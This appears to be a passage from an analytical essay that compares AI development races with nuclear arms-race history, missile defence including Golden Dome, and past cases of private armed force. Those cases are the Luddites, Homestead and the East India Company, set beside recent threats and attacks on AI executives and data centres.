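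Spies shortened the American monopoly. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, physicists at Los Alamos, separately gave Soviet intelligence details of the plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists had ideas for a lighter and more powerful design, but Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief who ran the project, had them copy the American bomb first because it had already worked. The historian David Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years. It could not save more because the Soviets still had to obtain uranium and build reactors.

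A thief could gain much more from AI. Situational Awareness warns that a state could steal the *weights* of an advanced system, the numbers that make up the trained model, instead of training its own. It would still need enough computers to run the copy, but it could close most of the gap almost at once.

The atomic monopoly gave the United States little control over Soviet behaviour. In September 1945 the Secretary of State, James Byrnes, went to a conference in London hoping the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket, and conceded nothing. Moscow also rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and in June Stalin blockaded West Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers, the type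 that had dropped the bombs on Japan, to Britain, but these aircraft could not carry atomic weapons.

Stalin had reasons not to be frightened. Fuchs had passed on figures for American production of bomb material, from which Soviet leaders could work out that the stockpile was small. Stalin's large army also helped deter American leaders from preventive war. And a threat to destroy Moscow over who governed Prague would not have been believable.

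The bomb may have been better at deterring the Soviet Union than at coercing it. Stalin did not shoot down the aircraft that supplied Berlin, and he lifted the blockade in May 1949. He approved North Korea's plan to invade the South only in early 1950, a few months after the first Soviet nuclear test. That timing suggests the American monopoly had restrained him, though the Communist victory in China and the withdrawal of American troops from South Korea had also changed his calculations.

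### The hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion, which releases far more energy. The United States exploded the first full-scale one, a device called Mike, on 1 November 1952. Its force equalled 10.4 million tons of TNT, about 700 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. But it weighed more than 70 tons, and no aircraft could have carried it.

The length of the American lead depends on which Soviet test counts as the equivalent. On 12 August 1953 the Soviet Union exploded what it called a hydrogen bomb, small enough for a bomber to carry. If that test counts, the lead lasted nine months. But this bomb was a single unit with layers of fusion fuel around an atomic core. Most of its energy still came from fission, as in an ordinary atomic bomb, and it was about one twenty-fifth as powerful as Mike. Its designers could not have enlarged it much.

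In Mike, radiation from an atomic bomb compressed a separate supply of fusion fuel. This two-stage arrangement let designers make explosions almost as large as they liked. The Soviet Union first tested a two-stage bomb on 22 November 1955, so by that measure the American lead was three years. The Soviet bomb was dropped from an aircraft. The United States already had hydrogen bombs that its bombers could carry in 1954, but it did not drop a two-stage bomb from an aircraft in a test until May 1956, six months after the Soviet Union.

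President Eisenhower later credited nuclear threats with ending the Korean War in July 1953, when the United States had the nuclear advantage by any measure. Stalin's death that March is at least as good an explanation. Governments could have similar trouble telling when a lead in AI begins or ends, since a rival might match the leader at writing software long before matching it at designing weapons.

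### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to the United States. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In August 1958 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. Politicians and journalists began to talk about a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy made it an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

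In September 1961 the Soviet Union had four launchers for intercontinental missiles at its one operational base, and a couple more at its test range. The United States had several dozen intercontinental missiles, in addition to the missiles on its submarines. American agencies still overestimated the Soviet force that month, at 10 to 25 launchers, although satellites had photographed much of Soviet territory.

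Khrushchev's bluff worked because American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and there could have been missiles in the rest. Eisenhower doubted that the missile gap existed but did not want to reveal how much the flights had shown him. The Air Force, which would operate many of the new American missiles, favoured the highest estimates of Soviet missile numbers.

Fear of a Soviet lead in missiles helped to produce an American one, even though the gap did not exist. Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap, but the administration went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles and a fleet of 41 missile submarines. In October 1961 it announced that the United States was far ahead. Khrushchev put shorter-range missiles in Cuba the next year, partly to make up the difference. After he had to withdraw them, the Soviet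 Union responded to the American lead with a much larger build-up of its own and caught up.

The American stockpile peaked in 1967 at 31,255 warheads, well over 100 times as many as in 1949. But the United States was in much more danger than in 1949, because the Soviet Union could now destroy most American cities and no number of additional American warheads could prevent that. The Soviet stockpile peaked in about 1986, at roughly 40,000 warheads by recent estimates and 45,000 by older ones.

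### Missile defence and multiple warheads

By the mid-1960s each side had a second-strike capability, which made a first strike pointless but also made defences look threatening.

Suppose a state has a missile defence that can stop 100 warheads, and its rival has 1,000. If the rival attacks first, 900 get through, so the defence hardly matters. But if the state attacks first and destroys 95% of the rival's warheads, the rival has only 50 left to fire back, and the defence can stop them all. Because the defence makes a large difference only if its owner strikes first, the rival has reason to suspect that the owner plans to do so. A defence that covers missile silos instead of cities is less alarming, because it protects the owner's ability to retaliate without weakening the rival's deterrent.

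In the 1960s the Soviet Union began building a missile defence around Moscow. Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, said in 1967 that defensive systems did not cause arms races. American planners feared that the defences would spread to the rest of the country. They responded partly by putting several separately targeted warheads on each missile to overwhelm any defence. The United States deployed these missiles from 1970.

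Putting several warheads on each missile also made it easier to attack first. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. With one warhead on each missile, a side that fires everything destroys 500 enemy missiles and has none of its own left. With three on each, it can attack all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles and keep 333 in reserve. The Soviet Union deployed missiles with up to ten warheads in the mid-1970s, and American analysts began to fear that their country's silos were vulnerable. By then the two countries had limited missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, but they kept the multiple warheads they had justified as an answer to those defences.

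President Ronald Reagan revived the idea of a national shield in March 1983 with the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars". Researchers investigated lasers and interceptors in orbit. Reagan admitted in the speech announcing the programme that defences combined with offensive weapons could look like part of an aggressive policy. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, replied within days that the Americans wanted to disarm the Soviet Union. At a summit in Reykjavik in 1986, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed abolishing nuclear weapons but failed to agree because Gorbachev wanted to confine SDI to the laboratory.

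The United States spent about $30 billion on SDI and never deployed the shield. Some of Reagan's supporters believe SDI helped win the Cold War by convincing Soviet leaders they could not compete. Pavel Podvig's study of Soviet documents, *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017), found that the programme worried Soviet leaders but did not persuade them to stop investing in missiles.

### Able Archer 83

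In November 1983, eight months after Reagan's speech, NATO held an exercise called Able Archer 83. Officers in command posts practised the procedures for ordering a nuclear strike after a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. The exercise involved no missiles or bombers. NATO held a similar exercise every year, though this one had new features, including changes to its communications.

Soviet intelligence had been looking since 1981 for signs that the West was planning a surprise nuclear attack, and Soviet planners thought an exercise would be good cover for one. NATO held its Able Archer exercise in November 1983, and American missiles that could reach the western Soviet Union in about ten minutes were due to arrive in West Germany later that month. During the exercise, Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert, and some loaded nuclear bombs onto aircraft. Leonard Perroots,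 the American general in charge of air force intelligence in Europe, noticed unusual activity and advised against raising the alert level in response.

How close this came to war is disputed. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which had access to secret American records, concluded that the United States might unknowingly have brought relations with the Soviet Union to a point where a small mistake could start a war. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain, also described real alarm in Moscow. But the historian Simon Miles argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that Soviet commanders knew it was an exercise and took only limited precautions. The Soviet Union did not mobilise its army or evacuate its cities, and East Germany, its ally, had a spy at NATO headquarters who could report that no attack was coming.

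The sceptics are probably right that Soviet leaders did not expect war that week. KGB officers abroad often reported warning signs they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for them. That is still worrying, because a search for evidence of an attack could produce it whether or not anybody was planning one. Perroots's decision not to recommend a matching alert also mattered, because Soviet officers would otherwise have seen American forces getting ready during an exercise they already distrusted. Reagan seems to have been surprised that anyone in Moscow could fear an American attack, and he took a more conciliatory tone in public from January 1984.

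### Golden Dome

The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered a national defense against every kind of missile attack, including attacks from Russia and China. He later named it Golden Dome.

Russia has responded to Golden Dome much as the Soviet Union did to SDI. RIA Novosti's *Гатилов усомнился в оборонительном характере "Золотого купола"* (2026) reports that Russia's envoy in Geneva claims the system includes offensive weapons, despite what Washington says about its purpose. Some American experts, including Lamb and Grego in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* (2026), are also alarmed.

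The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) that a missile shield broadly matching Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Interceptors in orbit would account for about 70% of the acquisition cost. According to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, the 7,800 interceptors in that design could engage only ten targets at once. Because they circle the Earth, most of them would be in the wrong place at any given moment. The orbital layer would therefore cost roughly $70 billion to acquire for each missile it could engage at one time, and a rival could build another missile for a tiny fraction of that.

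Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* reports that the shield CBO studied could handle an attack by North Korea or a small one by Russia or China, but that a full-scale Russian or Chinese attack would overwhelm it. CBO adds that the shield might therefore encourage an enemy to launch a large attack instead of a small one.

The Pentagon's plan is much narrower. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, puts its cost at $185 billion over ten years. In September 2026 he said that the first stage, due by 2028, would mostly connect existing systems to stop an attack by a rogue state or a surprise strike on American leaders (Arms Control Association, *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks*, 2026). A second stage, due by 2035, would add newer technology such as directed-energy weapons. Protecting leaders from a surprise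 strike is one of the less threatening uses of missile defence, because it makes retaliation more certain. Russia and China have no guarantee, however, that the second stage will be as limited.

Twelve companies passed ground tests for the space interceptors by August, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027. The Pentagon has since dropped SpaceX and two other firms from the competition to write the control software, and two more from work on launching the interceptors, according to The Insider's *SpaceX исключили из конкурса на разработку одного из ключевых компонентов системы ПРО*. Guetlein has said he will abandon the space interceptors if they cost too much.

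Funding is also uncertain. A Senate committee's bill of 16 November would provide $9.4 billion of the $17.1 billion the administration wanted from a separate spending package. The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026) notes that the bill is only a proposal and that the government is running on temporary funding that expires on 11 December. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that work is continuing with the previous year's money. The shield does not exist yet, but rivals have to plan for the one that might exist in 2035.

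### Whether AI could break the pattern

During the Cold War, each new weapon eventually met a countermeasure, and neither side could be confident of disarming the other. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to end this. He argues in Situational Awareness that better sensors and analysis could find even the quietest submarines and mobile missile launchers. On missile defence, he cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies reportedly stopped 99% of about 300 missiles. AI might also find an entirely new method, such as disabling a rival's warheads from a distance.

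The Israeli example is less encouraging than it sounds. Many of the 300 weapons were slow drones, and more missiles got through in later Iranian attacks. Iran was also using conventional explosives, so the three weapons that got through, 1% of the total, left only a few craters. If they had been nuclear, Israel could have lost three cities.

Fearon gives the fullest reply in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution* (2025), an essay in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. He first objects to arguments that allow AI any ability the laws of physics permit. He admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, but says nuclear weapons might then not be among that country's five worst problems. People could not trust even their own government with such an AI, so the prospect of building one would be a poor reason to race.

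He then suggests some limits on what even a superintelligence could do. It could not predict which of two plans a general would choose if the general decided by tossing a coin in private, at least until the order went out. It could not forecast events that depend on too many unobservable details. It also could not skip the work of building factories and training armed forces to use a new weapon, which requires thousands of decisions by people who want different things.

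A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons stores at nearly the same moment. If a rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all ten is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. There is then roughly a 10% chance that at least one survives, and a single submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy dozens of cities. If the attacker's chance of destroying each submarine is 95%, at least one survives about 40% of the time.

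The chances would not be independent. A superintelligence might discover one flaw that gave every submarine away, or one hidden mistake might ruin the whole attack. Nobody can rehearse such an attack, so the attacker could not find out beforehand which of these would happen. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could calculate reliable odds for it. He cites a stronger claim by Edward Geist, a RAND researcher. Geist thinks combining the readings of huge numbers of sensors into one accurate picture may be too hard for any computer, and that a defender can make it harder by adding decoys.

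Hacking might paralyse a rival's command system, but Fearon expects the effect to be temporary. The attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before somebody repaired the damage.

He thinks a perfect shield is even less likely. A rival could use missiles that change course unpredictably, smuggle a small bomb into the country, or send one into a harbour on an underwater drone. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because of American missile defences. If submarines at sea became easy to detect, the great powers might put missile submarines in large lakes, where enemy ships and submarines could not reach them.

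Fearon also doubts that wealth would help the leader as much as it once did. Before 1945 a country with a much larger economy could usually build a larger army and win. He compares such wars to wrestling matches and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one. North Korea has less than a tenth of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, yet the United States, for all its superiority, has not persuaded it to give up its bomb. The United States would face the same difficulty if its economy grew tenfold with AI. It could still dominate countries without nuclear weapons, and Fearon accepts that AI might help a state seize disputed territory that its opponent would not risk nuclear war to keep.

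Fearon's case is convincing about confident, planned attacks but weaker about timing and accidents. Countermeasures take time, and he concedes that a state might briefly be vulnerable while it caught up. He also acknowledges that some countermeasures would make an accidental war more likely. For example, a government might preserve its power to retaliate by hiding bombs in an enemy's cities or by programming missiles to need no further contact after launch. A leading state that used AI to search for hidden submarines might therefore make its rivals more dangerous without ever gaining the ability to disarm them.

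### What a winner would do next

In the essay *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern asks people who favour racing what they would do with their lead after they won. He supposes that the United States reaches AGI a year or two before China. The Chinese government then declares an emergency and starts its own programme, which is now easier because everyone knows that AGI is possible and there is an example to copy or steal.

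It could hack Chinese projects to slow them down, or try to have rival systems banned and enforce the ban with air strikes on China. It could sell or share the technology, though then it would have had little reason to race. Or it could have a year of very fast economic growth before China caught up. Gwern suspects that most advocates of racing have not chosen among these options, and that those who have are assuming a future government will follow their plan. Asking the AGI for ideas would not help if its best suggestions were things the government had already refused to do.

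Gwern thinks the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have faced this question once they knew that neither Germany nor Japan was close to a bomb. The original reason for the project had gone, but work continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was one of the few who left for this reason, quitting Los Alamos in late 1944. The mathematician John von Neumann did propose keeping the American lead by attacking the Soviet Union at once. Gwern thinks this plan was workable in theory, whatever its other faults, but says it was never going to happen.

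One answer advocates of racing can give is Aschenbrenner's point that a lead leaves time for safety work. If researchers then told their rivals how to keep advanced AI under control, the lead would have been useful even though it ended.

His other answer, in Situational Awareness, is to offer other countries the peaceful benefits of AI if they accept limits, as was done with nuclear technology, and to back the offer with American military power. But American and Soviet diplomats drafted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty together, and by 1968, when it was signed, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China already had the bomb. The treaty restrained many weaker countries but did not make the Soviet Union give up its weapons. China did not join until 1992, so the treaty is a poor precedent for a plan that would have to bind China.

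## Whether owners of new technology have armed against the public

Treaties between governments do not stop private citizens from attacking the owners of a technology. De Garis expected opponents of AI to burn factories and murder the heads of companies, and AI's builders to arm themselves in response. Owners of earlier machines and factories faced similar violence, and some of them shot at their attackers.

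### Rawfolds Mill

The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines they blamed for low pay, lost jobs and poor cloth. They began in Nottinghamshire in 1811 and signed their threatening letters "Ned Ludd", after a legendary weaver. In Yorkshire most of them were croppers, skilled men who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy hand shears. The shearing frame let less skilled workers do the same job much faster.

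Early in 1812 the Yorkshire Luddites wrecked one workshop after another and met little resistance. On 15 March they attacked Frank Vickerman's works near Huddersfield, partly because he had served on a committee against them.

William Cartwright, who ran Rawfolds Mill near Cleckheaton, decided to fight. He slept in the mill with four of his workmen and five soldiers, barricaded the stairs and prepared places to shoot from. On the night of 11 April more than 100 men attacked. They could not break down the door under fire and left after about 20 minutes. Two of them died of their wounds. One of the soldiers inside had refused to shoot for fear of hitting his friends, and a court martial sentenced him to a flogging.

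The Luddites then turned from attacking mills to attacking their owners. A week after the battle, somebody shot at Cartwright on the road and missed. On 28 April four men ambushed William Horsfall, who owned a mill at Marsden, on his way home from market and wounded him fatally. Horsfall had talked of riding through Luddite blood, and by some accounts he had mounted a cannon at his mill, but it could not protect him on the road. Rioters also changed targets at Middleton, near Manchester, where the defenders of Burton's Mill killed several of them on 20 April. The crowd came back the next day, found soldiers guarding the mill, and burned down a house that belonged to the Burton family.

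The state used far more force than any owner. In March 1812 Parliament had made it a capital crime to break knitting frames. The government eventually sent about 12,000 soldiers to the troubled districts, more than Wellington had taken to Portugal in 1808, as the historian Eric Hobsbawm pointed out in *The Machine Breakers* (1952). One of Horsfall's attackers informed on the others. In January 1813 the authorities at York hanged three men for the murder and 14 more for the attack on Rawfolds and other crimes.

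Cartwright deserves some of the credit for ending the attacks on large mills. The Yorkshire Luddites never tried to storm another one, and for the rest of the year they mostly raided houses for guns. The executions came too late to explain that change. But half of the defenders at Rawfolds were soldiers, so even the most famous private defence of the period depended on the army. Cartwright's defence also did nothing to catch the men who killed Horsfall. Troops, informers and trials broke up the movement, and cheaper food and better trade probably helped.

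Private guards failed elsewhere, as in 1816, when Luddites overpowered the watchmen at John Heathcoat's lace factory in Loughborough, shot one of them and destroyed more than 50 machines. Heathcoat moved his business to Devon. The state's victory did not last either. In 1826 hungry Lancashire weavers destroyed about 1,000 power looms in three days.

### Homestead

In 1892 the Carnegie Steel Company hired an armed force to take control of its own plant at Homestead, Pennsylvania, the best-known American case of a company doing so. Carnegie was one of the most advanced manufacturers in the world, and machinery at Homestead had reduced its need for skilled workers. However, the dispute was over wages and the survival of the steelworkers' union, not the technology itself.

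Henry Clay Frick, who ran the company for Andrew Carnegie, demanded a pay cut and locked the workers out. He surrounded the works with a high fence and hired 300 guards from the Pinkerton agency, then the largest private police force in the world. On 6 July the guards arrived on two river barges, where thousands of workers and townspeople were waiting for them. Witnesses disagreed about who fired first. The battle lasted most of the day and killed at least seven workers and three Pinkertons. The guards surrendered, and the crowd beat many of them as they left the barges.

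The Pinkertons failed to secure the plant for Frick, but the bloodshed they helped cause led the governor of Pennsylvania to send thousands of state militiamen. The militiamen arrived six days after the battle and took back the plant. Under their protection, the company brought in new workers. The strike collapsed in November, and the union took decades to recover.

As in Yorkshire, someone then attacked a man on the owner's side. On 23 July Alexander Berkman, an anarchist with no connection to the union, shot and stabbed Frick in his office. Frick survived, and the attack greatly reduced the public sympathy the strikers had gained from the battle.

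Both houses of Congress investigated the use of Pinkertons. The Anti-Pinkerton Act of 1893 forbade the federal government to employ the agency's staff or those of similar organisations, but companies could still hire them. Several states went further and banned armed guards from other states, but the practice continued. Until 1931, coal and steel companies in Pennsylvania paid for their own Coal and Iron Police, to whom the state gave police powers. Companies that used armed guards on a large scale usually ended up needing the army as well. In West Virginia, mine owners hired Baldwin–Felts agency guards against strikers in 1912. About 50 people died violently in that dispute, and the governor declared martial law.

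### The East India Company

Cartwright and Frick could call on a government stronger than they were, but the East India Company operated thousands of miles from its own government. English merchants founded the company in 1600 to trade with Asia, and it grew into a ruler with the largest private army in history. By the early nineteenth century it had roughly 200,000 soldiers, by some counts twice as many as the British army. Most were Indians, known as sepoys, who served under British officers.

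The East India Company's arms were at first defensive, and they alarmed the local ruler. In 1756 the company was strengthening its fort at Calcutta because it feared a French attack. The Nawab of Bengal, Siraj ud-Daulah, ordered it to stop, and when its response did not satisfy him, he captured the city. The company sent an army under Robert Clive, who defeated the Nawab at Plassey in June 1757 with about 3,000 men, after secretly arranging for one of the Nawab's commanders to change sides. The company then put that commander on the throne. By 1765 it had the right to collect Bengal's taxes, which it could use to pay for more soldiers.

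Over the following decades, the British East India Company fought its commercial rivals, the French and the Dutch, as well as Indian states such as Mysore. Its new subjects had little protection from it. During the Bengal famine of 1770, which killed millions of people by most estimates, the company kept collecting taxes.

The British state took control of the company slowly. War costs and the famine helped push the company close to bankruptcy in 1772, and Parliament lent it money in return for more supervision. A law of 1784 gave ministers the final say over its policy in India. The company kept its army, but in May 1857 the sepoys of its largest force, the Bengal Army, mutinied. The revolt spread across northern India, and British and loyal Indian troops took more than a year to defeat it. By one rough estimate, 800,000 Indians died in the fighting and in the famines and disease that came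 with it. In 1858 Parliament transferred the company's territory and soldiers to the Crown.

Arming was very profitable for the East India Company's shareholders for a long time. It is the strongest historical example both for people who think a company can gain by having its own army and for people who fear that it might. Supporters of a state monopoly on force could add that about a century passed between Plassey and the end of the company's army, even though the company was always legally subject to Parliament. Many members of Parliament owned its shares, and a letter to Calcutta took months.

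The East India Company is only loosely comparable to an AI project. It had a royal charter that let it make war, and it worked in a region where the Mughal Empire was breaking up. Its advantages were mostly money, drilled infantry and political skill, which its enemies could copy and often did. It made its profits from controlling land and trade, whereas an AI company can sell its product without conquering anyone. A data centre in Virginia is also near the government that could seize it. The comparison becomes more relevant if an AI project moves to a weak state, or if its lead becomes so large that its own government is weak by comparison.

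### Attacks on AI companies

No AI company is known to have an army or to want one, but AI executives have faced danger. In the early hours of 10 April 2026, somebody threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Thubron reports in *Sam Altman's San Francisco home targeted by Molotov cocktail and gunfire* that Altman's guards put out the fire and that police detained a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's offices, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building. Two days later, someone in a passing car appeared to fire a shot at the house, and police arrested two people.

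Prosecutors say the first suspect carried a document that called for the killing of AI executives and investors. He has pleaded not guilty, and ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that details about his mental health emerged at a hearing in July. He had apparently written that he feared AI would cause human extinction. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) reports that he had posted 34 messages over about two years on a public forum run by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. PauseAI condemned the attack and said he had no other involvement with the group. Months before the attack, one of its moderators had warned him that the group would ban anyone who called for violence.

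Other companies have received threats. *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year* (Lin, 2026) describes a man who entered Anthropic's lobby in April and told a guard that a top executive was "going to be killed". In August a user told Claude that he had bought a rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive in his sights. The company closed the account and called the police. The user later said he had been joking.

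Most of the violence and threats have come from opposition to data centres, and many of the victims are local officials. Four days before the attack on Altman's house, somebody fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre in his district, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Gibson and his eight-year-old son were inside but unhurt. Police had arrested nobody by September, according to Scripps News' *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*. Leaders of Tyrone Township in Michigan received a flood of abuse over a data centre that did not exist.

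Officials who vote against a project may still be threatened. The Tom's Hardware article *Officials nationwide face death threats and gunfire over AI data center projects* reports that the council of Marshall, Michigan, halted new data centres for a year and learned of a credible death threat less than two weeks later. Nobody knew whether the sender supported or opposed the data centres.

*Beyond Misuse*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, predicts that when the most obvious targets become harder to reach, attackers will choose easier ones that they connect with the same grievance. This fits the Luddite cases well. If executives hire bodyguards, researchers are in more danger, and if a company protects its campus, attackers may go for the power supply. In 2024 saboteurs stopped production at Tesla's factory near Berlin by attacking its electricity supply. But the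 shots at Gibson's home came before the attack on Altman's, so better protection after that attack cannot explain them. Local officials also make decisions of their own that people resent, and they would be targets even if no executive had guards.

### Guards, budgets and surveillance

The companies have responded mostly by hiring bodyguards and being cautious. According to Lin, Anthropic spent $2.75 million in 2025 on protecting its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and $1.29 million on protecting his sister Daniela, the company's president. Meta spent about $22.5 million on protecting Mark Zuckerberg and his family, including a $14 million allowance. Both companies decided on this spending before the attacks of April 2026.

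Ordinary staff get cheaper protection. World Journal's *頂尖AI公司防間諜 要求員工別做「這些事」* reports that OpenAI has asked employees not to wear clothes with its logo outside the office and that Anthropic tells its staff to hide their badges. These precautions are meant to guard against spies as well as violent protesters. In October police arrested a former OpenAI engineer who had allegedly hidden a recording device in an executive meeting room.

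Data centres will need more protection. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) recommends spending at least $2 billion more on cyber and physical defences by 2030, alongside at least $500 billion on computing. At those minimums, the defences would cost 0.4% as much as the computing. A company that can afford the data centre can easily afford fences and guards, so a lack of money does not explain why AI companies have not armed more heavily.

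Some owners protect themselves by watching people. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*, reports on one company's plans to do this. Police do it too. Sledge and Biddle (2026), in *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*, describe a police document showing that Philadelphia officers search social media for posts against data centres. Watching for threats is sensible and far less dangerous than hiring 300 riflemen, but a search for criticism will mostly find people who have done nothing wrong. *Beyond Misuse* warns that treating opposition to AI as extremism is likely to make violence worse, since people turn to violence partly because they think nobody will listen to lawful complaints.

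### How much of the opposition is violent

Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026) reports that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, found only two anti-AI attacks in the United States that met its definition of terrorism, one on Gibson's home and one on Altman's. Neither attack killed anyone, and the researchers found no link between the two and no organised campaign.

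Threats are much more common than attacks. Liferaft, a security firm that sells protection against such threats, told reporters that online threats against AI executives and data centres rose sevenfold between late February and May 2026. The total can still be small if the starting number was low. The Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026), based on posts from X and Reddit, found that credible threats made up only a fraction of the posts against data centres. Most of the violent posts were about damaging infrastructure, not hurting people.

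Disapproval of AI is widespread. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) cites YouGov polling in which negative views of AI rose from 34% to just over 50% in three years. SOFX's *FBI, DHS Track Anti-Tech Extremism as AI Backlash Grows* cites an NBC News survey in which 46% of registered voters viewed AI negatively. Opinion about data centres is more mixed. Thubron's *13 shots fired at Indianapolis councilman's home* cites a Pew survey of 8,512 American adults in January 2026. More respondents thought data centres were bad for the environment and energy costs than thought they were good, but the largest group expected them to help with jobs and tax revenue.

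If half of American adults dislike AI, that is more than 100 million people, and police have linked a handful of them to violence. In another industry, a gunman killed Brian Thompson, the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, in December 2024. Worryingly, 41% of voters aged 18 to 29 in a later Emerson College poll considered the killing at least somewhat acceptable. These respondents are very unlikely to shoot anybody, but their approval might encourage someone more likely to.

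Lawful opposition has done far more than violence to slow the construction of data centres. Data Center Watch, which follows local disputes, counted $98 billion of projects that opponents blocked or delayed between March and June 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Political Battle Over Data Centers Turns Violent in Indianapolis* (2026) reports that more than a dozen projects in Indiana failed to get planning permission. Voters in a small Missouri town removed half of their council over a $6 billion data centre, according to Futurism. By August 2026 there were more than 500 local restrictions across the country, and New York had put a statewide halt on very large data centres. A company cannot use weapons against a planning committee, and would probably lose the next vote if it seemed to threaten one.

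Some protests are hard to classify. *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that protesters ransacked an AI laboratory in September 2026 and left graffiti urging people to burn data centres. In Amsterdam, police arrested 150 to 200 people at a Microsoft data centre site after some of them broke through the fences. Tom's Hardware's *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent* says that the organisers had planned a peaceful protest and that another group seems to have joined it. Armed guards would have struggled to tell the two groups apart, and shooting into the crowd could have turned a trespass into a deadly clash like the one at Homestead in 1892.

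### What a company may lawfully do

American law lets owners protect a building but gives them very little power beyond that. Most states let a company arm licensed guards. In general, guards may use reasonable force to remove an intruder but may kill only to prevent death or serious injury. An owner cannot avoid these limits by using a machine. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Supreme Court of Iowa upheld damages of $30,000 for a thief who had lost part of his leg to a shotgun trap in an empty farmhouse.

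Every US state has some law or constitutional rule against unauthorised private armies, and federal law bars companies from buying new machine guns for their own use. Nuclear power stations are an exception, because since 2005 their operators have been able to ask the federal regulator for permission to give guards heavier weapons, including machine guns. If the government considered data centres equally important, it could create a similar system for them and decide who had the weapons and under what rules.

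Drones are a bigger gap in a company's defences. US law treats a drone as an aircraft, so shooting one down can be a serious federal crime, even over the company's own land. A private company also cannot legally jam its radio signal. Only a few federal departments could lawfully bring drones down until a law of December 2025 extended the power to state and local police with suitable training, but not to private owners. A company can watch for drones and call the police, but the drone may be gone before they arrive. Not every intruding drone is an attack. In 2018 Greenpeace crashed one into a building at a French nuclear plant to show that security was poor, and a parliamentary inquiry soon took up the complaint.

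The law is equally strict about retaliating against hackers. A company may block them and repair its own systems, but the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act generally forbids it to break into their machines. Members of Congress proposed an exception in 2017 and 2019, but neither proposal became law. An AI company would need the government's permission to hack back, even if it were better at it than any government agency.

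### The trouble with famous cases

In the British and American cases, private force sometimes held a building for a night, but it did not identify attackers, protect owners on the road or settle the dispute. When it killed people, a government with its own forces usually stepped in, and at Homestead that government took the company's side. Owners who could rely on such help had little need for a private army, and those without it could move, like Heathcoat after 1816. Only the East India Company used private arms to become a power in its own right, in a place where no stronger state would stop it.

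However, these episodes are famous because people died. Suppose that 100 mills have armed guards and 100 do not. Luddites attack two of the guarded mills, fail both times and lose several men. They quietly wreck 20 of the unguarded mills. If the mills were otherwise alike, guards cut the chance of an attack from 20% to 2%. But historians will write mostly about the two battles, so their readers may conclude that guards lead to bloodshed.

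Guarded and unguarded factories probably faced different levels of danger. Owners in dangerous districts had more reason to hire guards, so a simple comparison would make guards look less useful than they were. But guards may also have diverted attackers to a neighbour's factory, protecting one owner without making the district safer. Nobody has compiled a list of guarded and unguarded factories that could separate these effects, and the three or four well-known battles are too few to do so.

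The bias most affects the evidence on light protection. Banks, laboratories and nuclear power stations have had armed guards for decades, and most of those guards have never fired at anyone. There is almost no record of the attacks they deterred, because nobody reports an arsonist who sees a guard and leaves. The violent cases are better evidence about large hired forces like the Pinkertons at Homestead, because a company that sends 300 armed men against a crowd will probably be noticed whether the plan works or fails.

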